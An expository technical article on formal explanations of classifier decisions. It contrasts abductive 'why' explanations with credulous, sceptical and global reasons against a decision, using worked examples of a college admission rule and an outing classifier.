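# Credulous sufficient reasons and their relation to abductive and contrastive explanations of classifier decisions

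## Classifiers, feature values and the two questions an explanation can answer

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into a fixed list of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Some classifiers are short lists of rules that anyone can read. Many others are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell by looking at one why it refused a particular application. The field of explainable AI tries to supply these reasons. Much of its work concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different class. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, sorted these explanations into five types and argued that nearly all existing methods produce only one, the credulous sufficient reason.

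### Features, literals and instances

A feature is a property of a case, such as income or temperature, and its domain is the set of values it can take. Amgoud and Cooper require every domain to be finite and contain at least two values. A literal pairs a feature with a value from its domain, such as (temperature, hot). A partial assignment is a set of literals that gives each feature at most one value, such as {(temperature, hot), (activity, reading)}. The set {(temperature, hot), (temperature, mild)} is not a partial assignment because it gives temperature two values. An instance is a partial assignment that gives every feature a value, so it is a complete input to the classifier.

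The feature space is the set of all instances. Its size is the product of the domain sizes, so it grows quickly as features are added. Two features with three values each give nine instances, while sixty yes/no features give more than 10<sup>18</sup>.

A classifier κ (kappa) is then a function from the feature space to a finite set of at least two classes. It assigns exactly one class to every instance, including combinations of values that never occur in real life. It must also be surjective, meaning that each class is assigned to at least one instance. Every instance can therefore be compared with another that has a different class. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) requires only that κ is not constant, which is enough for the same consequence, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) also allows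 infinite domains such as the real numbers.

### Overwriting an instance and comparing two

Counterfactual explanations are about changed inputs, so the notation needs a way to change one. Take an instance x and a partial assignment E. The expression x↓E stands for x with the values in E written over it: features that occur in E take their value from E, and all the others keep the value they have in x. In symbols,

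x↓E = E ∪ {(f, v) ∈ x : E contains no (f, v′) with v′ ≠ v}.

With two binary features, let x = {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)} and E = {(f₂, 1)}. Then x↓E = {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)}. Since x↓E is always a full instance, κ assigns it a class.

Conversely, the difference y \ x takes two instances and gives the literals of y that are not in x. If y is the instance {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)} just obtained, then y \ x = {(f₂, 1)}, which is E again. The order matters, because x \ y = {(f₂, 0)} contains the old value of f₂ instead of the new one.

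Writing y \ x over x always gives back y. In the other direction, overwriting x with E and then taking the difference (x↓E) \ x gives back E only when E and x share no literal. If E had been {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)}, overwriting x with it would have produced the same y as before, because f₁ was already 0, and the difference would again have been {(f₂, 1)}, without the literal (f₁, 0). A difference therefore contains one literal for each feature on which the two instances disagree, and nothing else.

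### "Why this class?" and "why not another class?"

Amgoud and Cooper use the example of Alice, whose loan application a bank has turned down, to distinguish "why did the bank refuse her?" from "why didn't the bank approve her?", which are nearly the same question in everyday speech. They answer the why question with Alice's actual annual income, $20K. Their answer to the why-not question is that she would have been eligible with an annual income of $35K, which she does not have.

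Neither answer implies the other. If Alice learns that her $20K income is enough to have her application rejected, she still doesn't know what income would get it approved, since $25K might fail too. If she learns that $35K would have worked, she knows this only for applicants who match her in every other respect. Someone with a $35K income and heavier debts might still be rejected.

The logical form of the two answers explains the gap. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write the why answer as a universal statement that every instance sharing these values with x has the class of x, whatever its other values are, so a single exception makes it false. They write the why-not answer as an existential statement, which is true if at least one instance that agrees with x outside the selected features has a different class.

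When there are more than two classes, the why-not question is also ambiguous, because "another class" can mean any other class or a particular one. Ignatiev and colleagues treat both versions and call an explanation "targeted" when it concerns a particular class. Amgoud and Cooper's definitions require only that the class change.

### What a formal explanation adds, and what it costs

Much of the best-known explanation software is heuristic. It probes the model on a sample of inputs, or fits a simpler model to its behaviour, and reports what looks important. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the danger with a made-up story. Bessie and Clive apply to the same bank for a loan, and only Bessie gets one. The bank's software gives both of them the same explanation, that their age is between 30 and 45 and their income is between 50K and 70K. Those facts are true of both applicants, so they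 cannot explain why the decisions differed. They also cite experiments in which such clashes occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. We can infer little about the typical frequency from this worst case.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example about SHAP, a popular tool that scores each feature's importance. The model has two binary features and a numerical output. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 3/2 if the second feature is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, whatever the value of the second.

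The theory behind SHAP fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, in every order, and scores each feature by the average change in expected output when it is fixed. In a toy model with two features, only the first of which matters, fixing the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it after the second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so the feature that matters scores 0, while the irrelevant feature scores 1/4. This example proves that the scores can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do.

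Formal explainable AI replaces the sampling with proof. A program translates the classifier into logical or arithmetical constraints and passes them to an automated solver. To test the claim that every applicant with certain values gets a refusal, the solver looks for a counterexample, an instance with those values and a different class. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds across the entire feature space. It can usually do this without checking the instances one by one. A why-not claim requires the same kind of search to find an instance, which is then the evidence for the claim.

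This requires access to the model itself, with its trees or weights, and the solver has to reason about the whole feature space. For tabular data this can be quite fast. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets on a laptop, using ensembles of 50 shallow trees per class, and needed on average 1.5 seconds to answer the why question and 0.8 seconds to answer the why-not question. They also handled neural networks, but only tiny ones, with 273 to 1,121 parameters. For large networks, the amount of computation is still the main obstacle, according to *FAME* (2026). Its method can handle an image-recognition network because it accepts "abstract" explanations, which may not be truly minimal.

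People who cannot open the model, or for whom the search takes too much computation, can use explanations based on a sample of instances. Létoffé and colleagues describe these with the same logical definitions, except that "every instance" becomes "every instance in this sample". The check is then fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample, so an input outside it can still be an exception.

### Two small classifiers

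Two examples are small enough that a reader can verify any claim about them without a solver. One is a rule for college admission that goes back to Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. It has four binary features: E (passed the entrance exam), F (is applying for the first time), W (has work experience) and G (has a good grade average). The classifier admits an applicant if and only if

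E = 1 and (F = 0 or W = 1 or G = 1).

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) restates the admission rule as five if-then rules. The rule admits seven of the sixteen possible applicants. It rejects all eight who failed the exam and one who passed, the first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades. Three of Darwiche and Hirth's applicants are useful examples.

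| Applicant | E | F | W | G | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | admit |
| Greg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | admit |
| Jackie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | deny |

Greg and Jackie differ only on the exam. If x is Jackie's application and y is Greg's, then y \ x = {(E, 1)}, and replacing Jackie's exam literal with this one gives Greg's application. Susan differs from Jackie on all four features, so the difference between their applications has four literals.

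Binary features hide a complication, because a binary feature has only one other value to change to. The second example, from Amgoud and Cooper, brings it out. Their classifier picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach on any hot day. It chooses the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. In all other cases it chooses the cinema. These are all nine instances:

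| Instance | Temperature | Favourite activity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | hot | climbing | beach |
| x₂ | mild | climbing | mountain |
| x₃ | freezing | reading | cinema |
| x₄ | freezing | skiing | mountain |
| x₅ | freezing | climbing | cinema |
| x₆ | hot | reading | beach |
| x₇ | hot | skiing | beach |
| x₈ | mild | reading | cinema |
| x₉ | mild | skiing | cinema |

Instance x₃ is a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, and its class is cinema. An explanation of why the class is not something else has to name both a feature and its new value. Naming only the activity is not enough, because changing it to skiing gives x₄, whose class is mountain, while changing it to climbing gives x₅, whose class is still cinema. The difference x₄ \ x₃ = {(activity, skiing)} includes both the feature and the new value.

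If x and y are instances with different classes, the set y \ x is a credulous sufficient reason against the class of x. It consists of new values that change the decision when the rest of x stays the same. "Sufficient reason" also has an older meaning. Darwiche and Hirth use it for a smallest set of the instance's own literals that guarantees its class, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim likewise used it in 2022 for what guarantees a class. A sufficient reason *for* a decision in this older sense, which many authors call an abductive explanation, answers the why question. A credulous sufficient reason *against* the decision answers the why-not question, and the two never share a literal.

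## Sufficient reasons for a decision: abductive explanations

The idea behind abductive explanations comes from Boolean logic. An implicant of a formula is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is a prime implicant if dropping any literal would leave a set that is no longer an implicant. Darwiche and Hirth cite 1950s papers by W. V. Quine and E. J. McCluskey, who were looking for ways to simplify Boolean formulas.

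*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses prime implicants to explain individual decisions. Its classifiers compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. The method first compiles such a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same output as the classifier for every input. A "PI-explanation" of a decision is a prime implicant whose literals all belong to the instance.

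Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, independently reached the same sets through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the class, the hypotheses are the instance's literals, and the background theory is the classifier, written as constraints. This approach needs only a solver that can check whether given literals entail a given class, not a decision diagram, so it also works for small neural networks. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, attribute the term "abductive explanation" to this line of work.

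Darwiche and Hirth replaced the name "PI-explanation" with "sufficient reason". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) credits their 2020 paper with the first use of the new name, but the 2020 paper notes that Lindner and Möllney had used it in 2019.

An abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the instance at hand. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes prime implicants as global, because they depend only on the classifier as a whole, and abductive explanations as local. The admission rule has three prime implicants for "admit": {(E, 1), (F, 0)}, {(E, 1), (W, 1)} and {(E, 1), (G, 1)}. Only the last is true of Susan, a first-time applicant without work experience, so it is the only abductive explanation for her admission.

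### The weak and the minimal version

Let x be an instance and S a subset of its literals. S is a weak abductive explanation of x if

κ(y) = κ(x) for every instance y with S ⊆ y.

S is a weak abductive explanation of a decision if it is sufficient for that decision. It is an abductive explanation if it is also minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets is sufficient and so it has no superfluous literals. A minimal explanation may not have the fewest literals possible, since the same decision can have one minimal explanation with one literal and another with three.

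The whole instance x is always a weak abductive explanation, since the only instance that contains it is x. Removing literals from x until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee yields an abductive explanation, so every decision has at least one. An abductive explanation is never empty, because the empty set would guarantee the same class for every instance and the classifier assigns at least two classes.

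Weak explanations are monotone, meaning that adding more of x's literals to one always gives another. Every instance that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one, so it already has the right class. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that this makes minimality much easier to check. A set with ten literals has 1,023 proper subsets, but it is enough to test the ten that lack exactly one literal. If any proper subset were sufficient, by monotonicity at least one of those ten would be too.

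### The deletion algorithm

The standard method for finding one abductive explanation starts with all the literals of the instance and goes through them in any order. For each literal, a solver looks for an instance that contains all the other literals still in the set but has a different class. The method keeps the literal if such an instance exists and otherwise removes it permanently. The literals left at the end form the explanation.

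The applicant (E, F, W, G) = (1, 1, 1, 1) passed the exam, is applying for the first time, and has work experience and good grades. The rule admits this applicant, and the algorithm runs as follows.

| Literal tested | Rest of the current set | Completion with "deny" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (E, 1) | (F, 1), (W, 1), (G, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | keep |
| (F, 1) | (E, 1), (W, 1), (G, 1) | none | drop |
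| (W, 1) | (E, 1), (G, 1) | none | drop |
| (G, 1) | (E, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | keep |

The result is {(E, 1), (G, 1)}. Testing grades before work experience would have given {(E, 1), (W, 1)} instead. The order of the tests determines which explanation we get, so someone who prefers an explanation that mentions grades rather than work experience can test work experience first.

One pass is enough, with one call to the solver per feature, because a literal that the algorithm keeps is still needed after later deletions. The algorithm keeps a literal when some instance y of a different class contains all the other literals in the current set. Later steps only remove literals, so y also contains all the other literals in the final set, and the kept literal is still needed to exclude y.

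Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the algorithm to 1991 work by Chinneck and Dravnieks on contradictory sets of constraints, and find the same procedure in a 1984 paper by Valiant. Some authors see it in John Stuart Mill's 1843 writings.

The argument for a single pass depends on monotonicity, which a popular relaxation lacks. Izza and colleagues also study explanations that need only make the class probable, meaning that at least a share δ of the instances containing S have the class of x. Suppose that two features each take the values 1, 2 and 3, and that the class is "yes" if both features are 1 or neither is. Let x be (1, 1) and δ be 0.5. Fixing either feature alone at 1 gives "yes" in only one case out of three, so the algorithm keeps both literals. But with nothing fixed, five of the nine instances are "yes", so the empty set already meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues found such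 failures rare in their experiments.

Finding an explanation with the fewest literals is harder. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues generates a smallest candidate and uses the solver to search for a counterexample. Any valid explanation must contain at least one of x's literals that the counterexample lacks, so the next candidate must include such a literal for every counterexample found so far. In the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

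### Reasons for admission and rejection

The admission rule, E = 1 and (F = 0 or W = 1 or G = 1), is simple enough that we can find every abductive explanation by hand. To guarantee admission, we need (E, 1) and one of (F, 0), (W, 1) or (G, 1). To guarantee rejection, we can fix (E, 0), or make the bracket false with (F, 1), (W, 0) and (G, 0). Each applicant's abductive explanations are the sets whose literals all hold for that applicant.

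| Applicant (E, F, W, G) | Decision | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | admit | {(E, 1), (W, 1)} and {(E, 1), (G, 1)} |
| Susan (1, 1, 0, 1) | admit | {(E, 1), (G, 1)} |
| Greg (1, 0, 1, 0) | admit | {(E, 1), (F, 0)} and {(E, 1), (W, 1)} |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | deny | {(E, 0)} and {(F, 1), (W, 0), (G, 0)} |
| Jackie (0, 0, 1, 0) | deny | {(E, 0)} |

The applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) has two explanations with no feature in common. The rule also rejects (1, 1, 0, 0), the same application with a pass in the exam, but someone who hears only the explanation about the exam might think that a pass would have been enough.

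Amgoud and Ben-Naim remark that the minimal reasons for each class correspond to the preconditions of their five if-then rules. The number is right, with three for admission and two for rejection, but the contents differ. Their second rule admits applicants with E = 1, F = 1 and W = 1. The literal (F, 1) appears only because the first rule has already dealt with F = 0. It is redundant in a reason, since {(E, 1), (W, 1)} guarantees admission without it.

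When features have more than two values, abductive explanations can be less general than they could be. In the outing example, the instance x₃ (freezing, reading) has the class cinema, and its only abductive explanation is the whole of x₃. Reading alone is not enough because a hot day leads to the beach, and freezing alone is not enough because a skier goes to the mountain. But reading on any day that isn't hot leads to the cinema. For such classifiers, *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) develops more general reasons that can include conditions like "not hot" instead of a single value.

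### How many reasons one decision can have

The number of explanations can become unmanageable. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision on one Republican had 30 PI-explanations, and even the two shortest involved nine votes each.

Decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret, can have exponentially many sufficient reasons for a single decision, even when the tree is small and we count only the reasons with the fewest literals. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*. For example, suppose a tree tests the yes/no features v₁, …, v<sub>k</sub> in turn and accepts if all are yes. At the first no, say for v<sub>i</sub>, it tests a backup feature w<sub>i</sub> instead and accepts or refuses based on that feature alone. This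 tree contains only 2k tests.

Now take an instance for which every answer is yes. A set of its literals guarantees acceptance only if it includes v<sub>i</sub> or w<sub>i</sub> for every i, because otherwise both answers could be no and the tree would refuse. One literal from each pair is enough, because if v<sub>i</sub> is the first to get a no, the set must contain w<sub>i</sub>, and the tree accepts. There are two choices for each pair, so the instance has 2<sup>k</sup> abductive explanations, all of the same length, which is 1,048,576 for 20 pairs (40 questions).

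Trees learned from real data can also have a very large number of sufficient reasons for a single decision. Audemard and colleagues report 482,185,073,664 for the classification of one image of a handwritten digit. The median number per decision was 16 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and over seven million on images of the digits 4 and 9. Two reasons for the same decision may have little in common, so a person shown one of them may learn little about the rest.

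The same authors suggest reporting which literals occur in every reason and which occur in at least one. For decision trees, a program can compute both lists in polynomial time without listing the reasons. Another digit image had about 19 million reasons, with six literals in all of them and 94 in at least one. The two lists are much easier to read than the full set of reasons, but they don't show which combinations of literals are sufficient.

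### Complete reasons and necessary reasons

Darwiche and Hirth's solution is to put all the reasons into one formula. The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, a statement that at least one of them holds. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) it is

E = 1 and (W = 1 or G = 1).

The complete reason can be a short formula even when the list of sufficient reasons is long. In the tree with the backup questions, the complete reason is that v₁ or w₁ is a yes, v₂ or w₂ is a yes, and so on up to vₖ or wₖ. This formula has k clauses, while the list has 2<sup>k</sup> entries.

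To compute a complete reason, Darwiche and Hirth start from a classifier written as a circuit that branches on one feature at a time. Suppose a classifier with binary features X, Y and Z gives a positive output if Z = 1 and X = 1, or if Z = 0 and Y = 1. The first step adds a third option, X = 1 and Y = 1, which gives a positive output whatever Z is. The second step deletes every option that requires a literal the instance lacks. For the instance with all three features equal to 1, this removes the option with Z = 0. The complete reason is then "Z = 1 and X = 1, or X = 1 and Y = 1", which contains both sufficient reasons.

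Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many reasons there are, but obtaining the circuit can be hard. Ignatiev and colleagues object that the compiled form of a classifier can be exponentially large in the worst case, and Shih and colleagues proved that compiling even a simple type of Bayesian classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. For decision trees, Darwiche and Ji avoid compilation by reading the complete reason directly off the tree. They can also handle numerical features, because a tree compares each one with only a few thresholds. If a tree tests petal width against 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, the four resulting intervals can serve as the feature's values.

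Having all the sufficient reasons matters when checking a decision for bias. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. In one of their examples, a college requires good grades and at least one of three things: passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. One sufficient reason for admitting her is her grades and her hometown, which is a protected feature. Another is her grades and the exam, neither of which is protected, so the decision on Lisa is unbiased. The first reason still proves that the classifier is biased against some other applicant.

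Darwiche and Hirth call a literal necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it. For (1, 1, 1, 1), only (E, 1) is necessary. If the necessary literals together form the only sufficient reason, they are the "necessary reason" for the decision. Susan's admission has the necessary reason {(E, 1), (G, 1)}, but the admission of (1, 1, 1, 1) has none.

They also prove that changing exactly one necessary literal always changes the decision, but this depends on the features being binary. In the outing example, both literals of x₃ are necessary, but the decision is still the cinema when reading is changed to climbing.

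Other authors use "necessary reason" differently. For Darwiche and Ji, it is an "or" statement that follows from the complete reason but would no longer follow if any part of it were removed. The applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has two, "E = 1" and "W = 1 or G = 1", and they correspond to the contrastive explanations of the decision. Amgoud and Cooper use the term for a part of the instance whose replacement changes the class, whichever new values its features take.

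### Axioms for explaining a class

Each of these reasons concerns a single instance. Amgoud and Ben-Naim instead study class explainers, which take a classifier and a class and return a set of reasons for the class as a whole. They start from desirable properties of the output, stated as axioms, rather than from a definition of "reason". Three of these axioms together ensure that the reasons are sufficient.

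- **Feasibility:** every reason for a class is part of at least one instance of that class.
- **Representativity:** every instance of a class contains at least one of the reasons for that class.
- **Coherence:** no instance can contain both a reason for one class and a reason for a different class.

The bank violated Coherence when it gave Bessie and Clive the same explanation for opposite decisions. The admission rule's minimal reasons satisfy Coherence because every reason for rejection conflicts with every reason for admission. The rejection reason {(E, 0)} conflicts with each reason for admission on the exam, and {(F, 1), (W, 0), (G, 0)} conflicts with each on one of the other three features.

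Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that a class explainer satisfies all three axioms if and only if it returns only sufficient reasons and these cover every instance of the class. Here, a sufficient reason for a class is a partial assignment that guarantees the class. It may contain superfluous literals, so it corresponds to a weak abductive explanation.

Assume the three axioms, and let L be a reason for class c. By Feasibility, L is part of an instance, so it gives no feature two values. Suppose L did not guarantee c. Then some instance y of another class d would contain L. By Representativity, y would also contain a reason for d. It would then contain reasons for two different classes, contradicting Coherence. So L is sufficient for c, and by Representativity the reasons cover the class.

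For the converse, assume that the explainer returns only sufficient reasons and that they cover the class. Any sufficient reason for class c extends to a full instance, which must have class c, so Feasibility holds. Representativity is the covering condition. Coherence holds because an instance containing sufficient reasons for two different classes would have to belong to both, but a classifier assigns each instance exactly one class.

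An explainer that returns every instance of the class as its own reason satisfies all three axioms, although it explains nothing. Amgoud and Ben-Naim therefore add Irreducibility, which requires that a reason no longer guarantee the class if any literal is dropped. They state that only the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons satisfies all four axioms.

This last claim seems too strong. In the classifier where Z decides whether X or Y counts, the positive class has three minimal reasons: {(X, 1), (Z, 1)}, {(Y, 1), (Z, 0)} and {(X, 1), (Y, 1)}. The first two cover every positive instance, because Z is always either 1 or 0. An explainer that leaves out the third therefore satisfies all four axioms, which guarantee that it returns only minimal reasons, but not that it returns all of them. Darwiche and Hirth use this classifier to criticise Shih and colleagues' algorithm, which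 can miss the third reason because it computes only enough prime implicants to cover the class.

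## Credulous and sceptical reasons against a decision

The only sufficient reason for Susan's admission, in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, is {(E, 1), (G, 1)}. Poor grades would have kept her out. With the rest of her application unchanged, she would have been a first-time applicant with neither good grades nor work experience, and the rule rejects such applicants. Amgoud and Cooper call {(G, 0)} a credulous sufficient reason against her admission.

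### The definition and an equivalent form

Let x be an instance and E a partial assignment. E is a credulous sufficient reason against κ(x) if

E = y \ x for some instance y with κ(y) ≠ κ(x).

The instance y is the witness. For {(G, 0)} the witness is the applicant (1, 1, 0, 0), who matches Susan on everything except grades. (Inside a literal, the letter E still stands for the exam.)

Amgoud and Cooper prove that exactly the same sets satisfy a condition that doesn't mention y:

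E ∩ x = ∅ and κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x).

In words, E contains only literals that are not in x, and overwriting x with them changes the class. The two conditions are equivalent. If E = y \ x for a witness y, then x↓E is y, which has a different class from x. Conversely, if E meets the second condition, then x↓E is the witness, since (x↓E) \ x is E.

Each condition excludes sets that the other allows. In x₃, the day is freezing and the friend likes reading. Substituting {freezing, skiing} into x₃ changes the class from cinema to mountain, but the set fails because freezing is already a value of x₃. The credulous reason is {skiing} alone. The set {mild} contains only a new value, but it fails because the class is still cinema on a mild day with a friend who likes reading.

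Every instance has at least one credulous reason, because any instance of another class can serve as a witness. A credulous reason is never empty, because overwriting nothing in x leaves its class unchanged.

Different witnesses always give different reasons, since a reason written over x gives back its witness. The number of credulous reasons is therefore the number of instances outside x's class. In the outing example, each value belongs to only one feature, so the values alone are enough to list the reasons:

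| Instance | Class | Credulous reasons against the class | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (hot, climbing) | beach | {mild}, {freezing}, {mild, reading}, {mild, skiing}, {freezing, reading}, {freezing, skiing} | 6 |
| x₂ (mild, climbing) | mountain | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing}, {hot, reading}, {hot, skiing}, {freezing, reading} | 7 |
| x₃ (freezing, reading) | cinema | {hot}, {skiing}, {hot, climbing}, {hot, skiing}, {mild, climbing} | 5 |

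With sixty yes/no features and two classes of equal size, each instance would have 2<sup>59</sup> credulous reasons, more than 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Nobody could read them all, so a practical explainer has to select some.

### Superfluous literals

The definition does not require a credulous reason to be minimal. For x₃, {hot, skiing} is a credulous reason although {hot} and {skiing} are each enough on their own. The pair {mild, climbing} is minimal, because a mild day with a reader and a freezing day with a climber both still lead to the cinema.

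Adding literals to a credulous reason can also stop it from being one. For x₂, {freezing} and {skiing} are both credulous reasons against the mountain, but together they give x₄, a freezing day with a skier, for which the classifier picks the mountain again. This never happens with weak abductive explanations, because they are monotone.

The shortcut of checking minimality by removing one literal at a time therefore fails too. Suppose a classifier with three binary features outputs whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and let x be (0, 0, 0). Changing all three features changes the class, but changing any two does not. The set {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1), (f₃, 1)} would therefore pass the test, even though it is not minimal, because changing any single feature is enough to change the class.

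### Sufficient for a decision, or sufficient to change it

The two meanings of "sufficient reason" are easiest to tell apart by the preposition. A sufficient reason *for* a decision guarantees it, while sufficient reasons *against* a decision concern how it could change. Amgoud and Cooper paraphrase the latter as "If it were the case that E, the decision would have been different."

The same set of literals can be a sufficient reason for the decision on one person and a credulous reason against the decision on another. For example, {(E, 0)} is the sufficient reason for the rejection of Jackie, who failed the exam, and a credulous reason against the admission of Susan, who passed. To know what a set of literals explains, a reader therefore needs to know which instance it concerns and whether it is a reason for or against the decision.

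The word "sufficient" is also weaker in "credulous sufficient reason" than in the older usage, because a credulous reason is sufficient given the rest of x, which it does not include. {(E, 1), (G, 1)} is sufficient in the older sense because it guarantees admission for every applicant who satisfies it. The credulous reason {(G, 0)} changes the decision on Susan only because she is also a first-time applicant without work experience. Greg satisfies (G, 0) too, and the college admits him.

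### Sceptical reasons

A sceptical sufficient reason doesn't depend on the rest of x. It is a set E of new literals such that every instance containing E has a class other than κ(x). In symbols,

E ∩ x = ∅ and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every instance y with E ⊆ y.

An instance that contains E is a completion of E. One of the completions is x↓E, so every sceptical reason is also credulous. The converse is false, and x₃ is a good test case because it allows only eight non-empty sets of new values:

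| New values | Class when written over x₃ | Classes of the other completions | Credulous? | Sceptical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {hot} | beach | beach, beach | yes | yes |
| {mild} | cinema | mountain, cinema | no | no |
| {climbing} | cinema | beach, mountain | no | no |
| {skiing} | mountain | beach, cinema | yes | no |
| {hot, climbing} | beach | none | yes | yes |
| {hot, skiing} | beach | none | yes | yes |
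| {mild, climbing} | mountain | none | yes | yes |
| {mild, skiing} | cinema | none | no | no |

Only {skiing} is credulous but not sceptical. On a freezing day its class is mountain, but x₉, a mild day with a friend who likes skiing, has the class cinema, as x₃ does. A set that gives every feature a new value has only one completion, so the two notions coincide for such sets.

For x₁, all six credulous reasons are sceptical, because only hot days lead to the beach and all six reasons change the temperature. For x₂, five of the seven are sceptical. The exceptions are {freezing} and {skiing}, which both occur in x₄, another mountain instance.

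In the admission example, the gap between the two kinds of reason depends heavily on the applicant:

| Applicant (E, F, W, G) | Decision | Credulous | Sceptical | Credulous but not sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | admit | 9 | 8 | {(W, 0), (G, 0)} |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | deny | 7 | 7 | none |
| Jackie (0, 0, 1, 0) | deny | 7 | 4 | {(E, 1)}, {(E, 1), (F, 1)}, {(E, 1), (W, 0)} |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | deny | 7 | 0 | all seven |

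Eight of the nine reasons against the decision to admit applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) include failing the exam, one for each combination of changes to the other three features. All eight are sceptical, because nobody who fails the exam gets in. The ninth, {(W, 0), (G, 0)}, is losing both the work experience and the good grades. It is not sceptical, because it leads to rejection only if F stays at 1. Someone who has applied before (F = 0) and passed the exam gets in without either.

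For the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), a credulous reason must include passing the exam and at least one of an earlier application, work experience or good grades. Any such combination guarantees admission, so all seven reasons are sceptical.

Jackie already has two of these qualifications, so passing the exam is enough for her. But {(E, 1)} is not a sceptical reason, because passing the exam does not help a first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades. A sceptical reason may not use Jackie's old values, so all four of hers include good grades, even though she doesn't need them.

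This restriction leaves the last applicant in the table, (1, 1, 0, 0), with no sceptical reason. Admission requires a pass in the exam, which this applicant already has, so no set of new literals can include a pass. Every such set therefore has a completion in which the applicant failed the exam.

A sceptical reason against the decision on x exists exactly when some instance that shares no value with x has a different class. Such an instance is a sceptical reason because its only completion is itself. Conversely, if a sceptical reason exists, giving each remaining feature a value different from x's produces an instance that shares no value with x and must have a different class. The college rejects (1, 1, 0, 0) and also rejects (0, 0, 1, 1), the only applicant who differs from it on every feature, so there is no sceptical reason against the first rejection.

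### Global reasons

A global sufficient reason against κ(x) also rules out the class in every completion, but it may contain old literals of x. The definition is

κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every instance y with E ⊆ y.

At least one literal in E is not in x, because otherwise x would contain E. The condition depends only on the class of x, so all instances of a class have the same global reasons.

For the cinema there are six: {hot} and the five complete instances with another class, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₆ and x₇. Two of them, x₄ (freezing, skiing) and x₆ (hot, reading), share a value with x₃. Removing those two leaves exactly the four sceptical reasons for x₃.

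A global reason can include the condition that a credulous reason leaves out. The set {(F, 1), (W, 0), (G, 0)} is a global sufficient reason against admission. The applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) already has the literal (F, 1), and removing it from the set leaves the credulous reason {(W, 0), (G, 0)}. The longer set still holds for other applicants.

### Necessary reasons and the five types

The remaining two types are necessary reasons, which consist of old values whose loss changes the class. A *global necessary reason* is a non-empty set E of literals that every instance of class κ(x) contains. For example, {hot} is a global necessary reason for the beach and {(E, 1)} is one for admission, while the cinema, the mountain and rejection have none.

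A *sceptical necessary reason* is a subset E of x such that replacing all of E's values, while keeping the rest of x the same, changes the class for every choice of new values. For x₃, {reading} fails because the class is still cinema when climbing replaces reading. For x₂, {mild} and {climbing} both qualify, but {mild, climbing} does not, because the class is still mountain when freezing and skiing replace them.

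| Type | Literals in E | Instances that must have a different class | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | old | all that lack at least one literal of E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sceptical necessary | old | all that differ from x on exactly the features in E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Global sufficient | at least one new | all that contain E | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Sceptical sufficient | only new | all that contain E | 6 | 5 | 4 |
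| Credulous sufficient | only new | x↓E | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Amgoud and Cooper regard three of the five types of reason as new: sceptical necessary, global sufficient and sceptical sufficient reasons. Global necessary reasons come from Amgoud and Ben-Naim's 2022 work.

If all features are binary, a feature has only one new value, so "every choice of new values" is a single choice. The sceptical necessary reasons then name the same features as the credulous sufficient ones, with the old values instead of the new. For example, Susan's credulous reason {(G, 0)} corresponds to the necessary reason {(G, 1)}. This correspondence fails with larger domains, where x₃ has five credulous reasons but no necessary ones.

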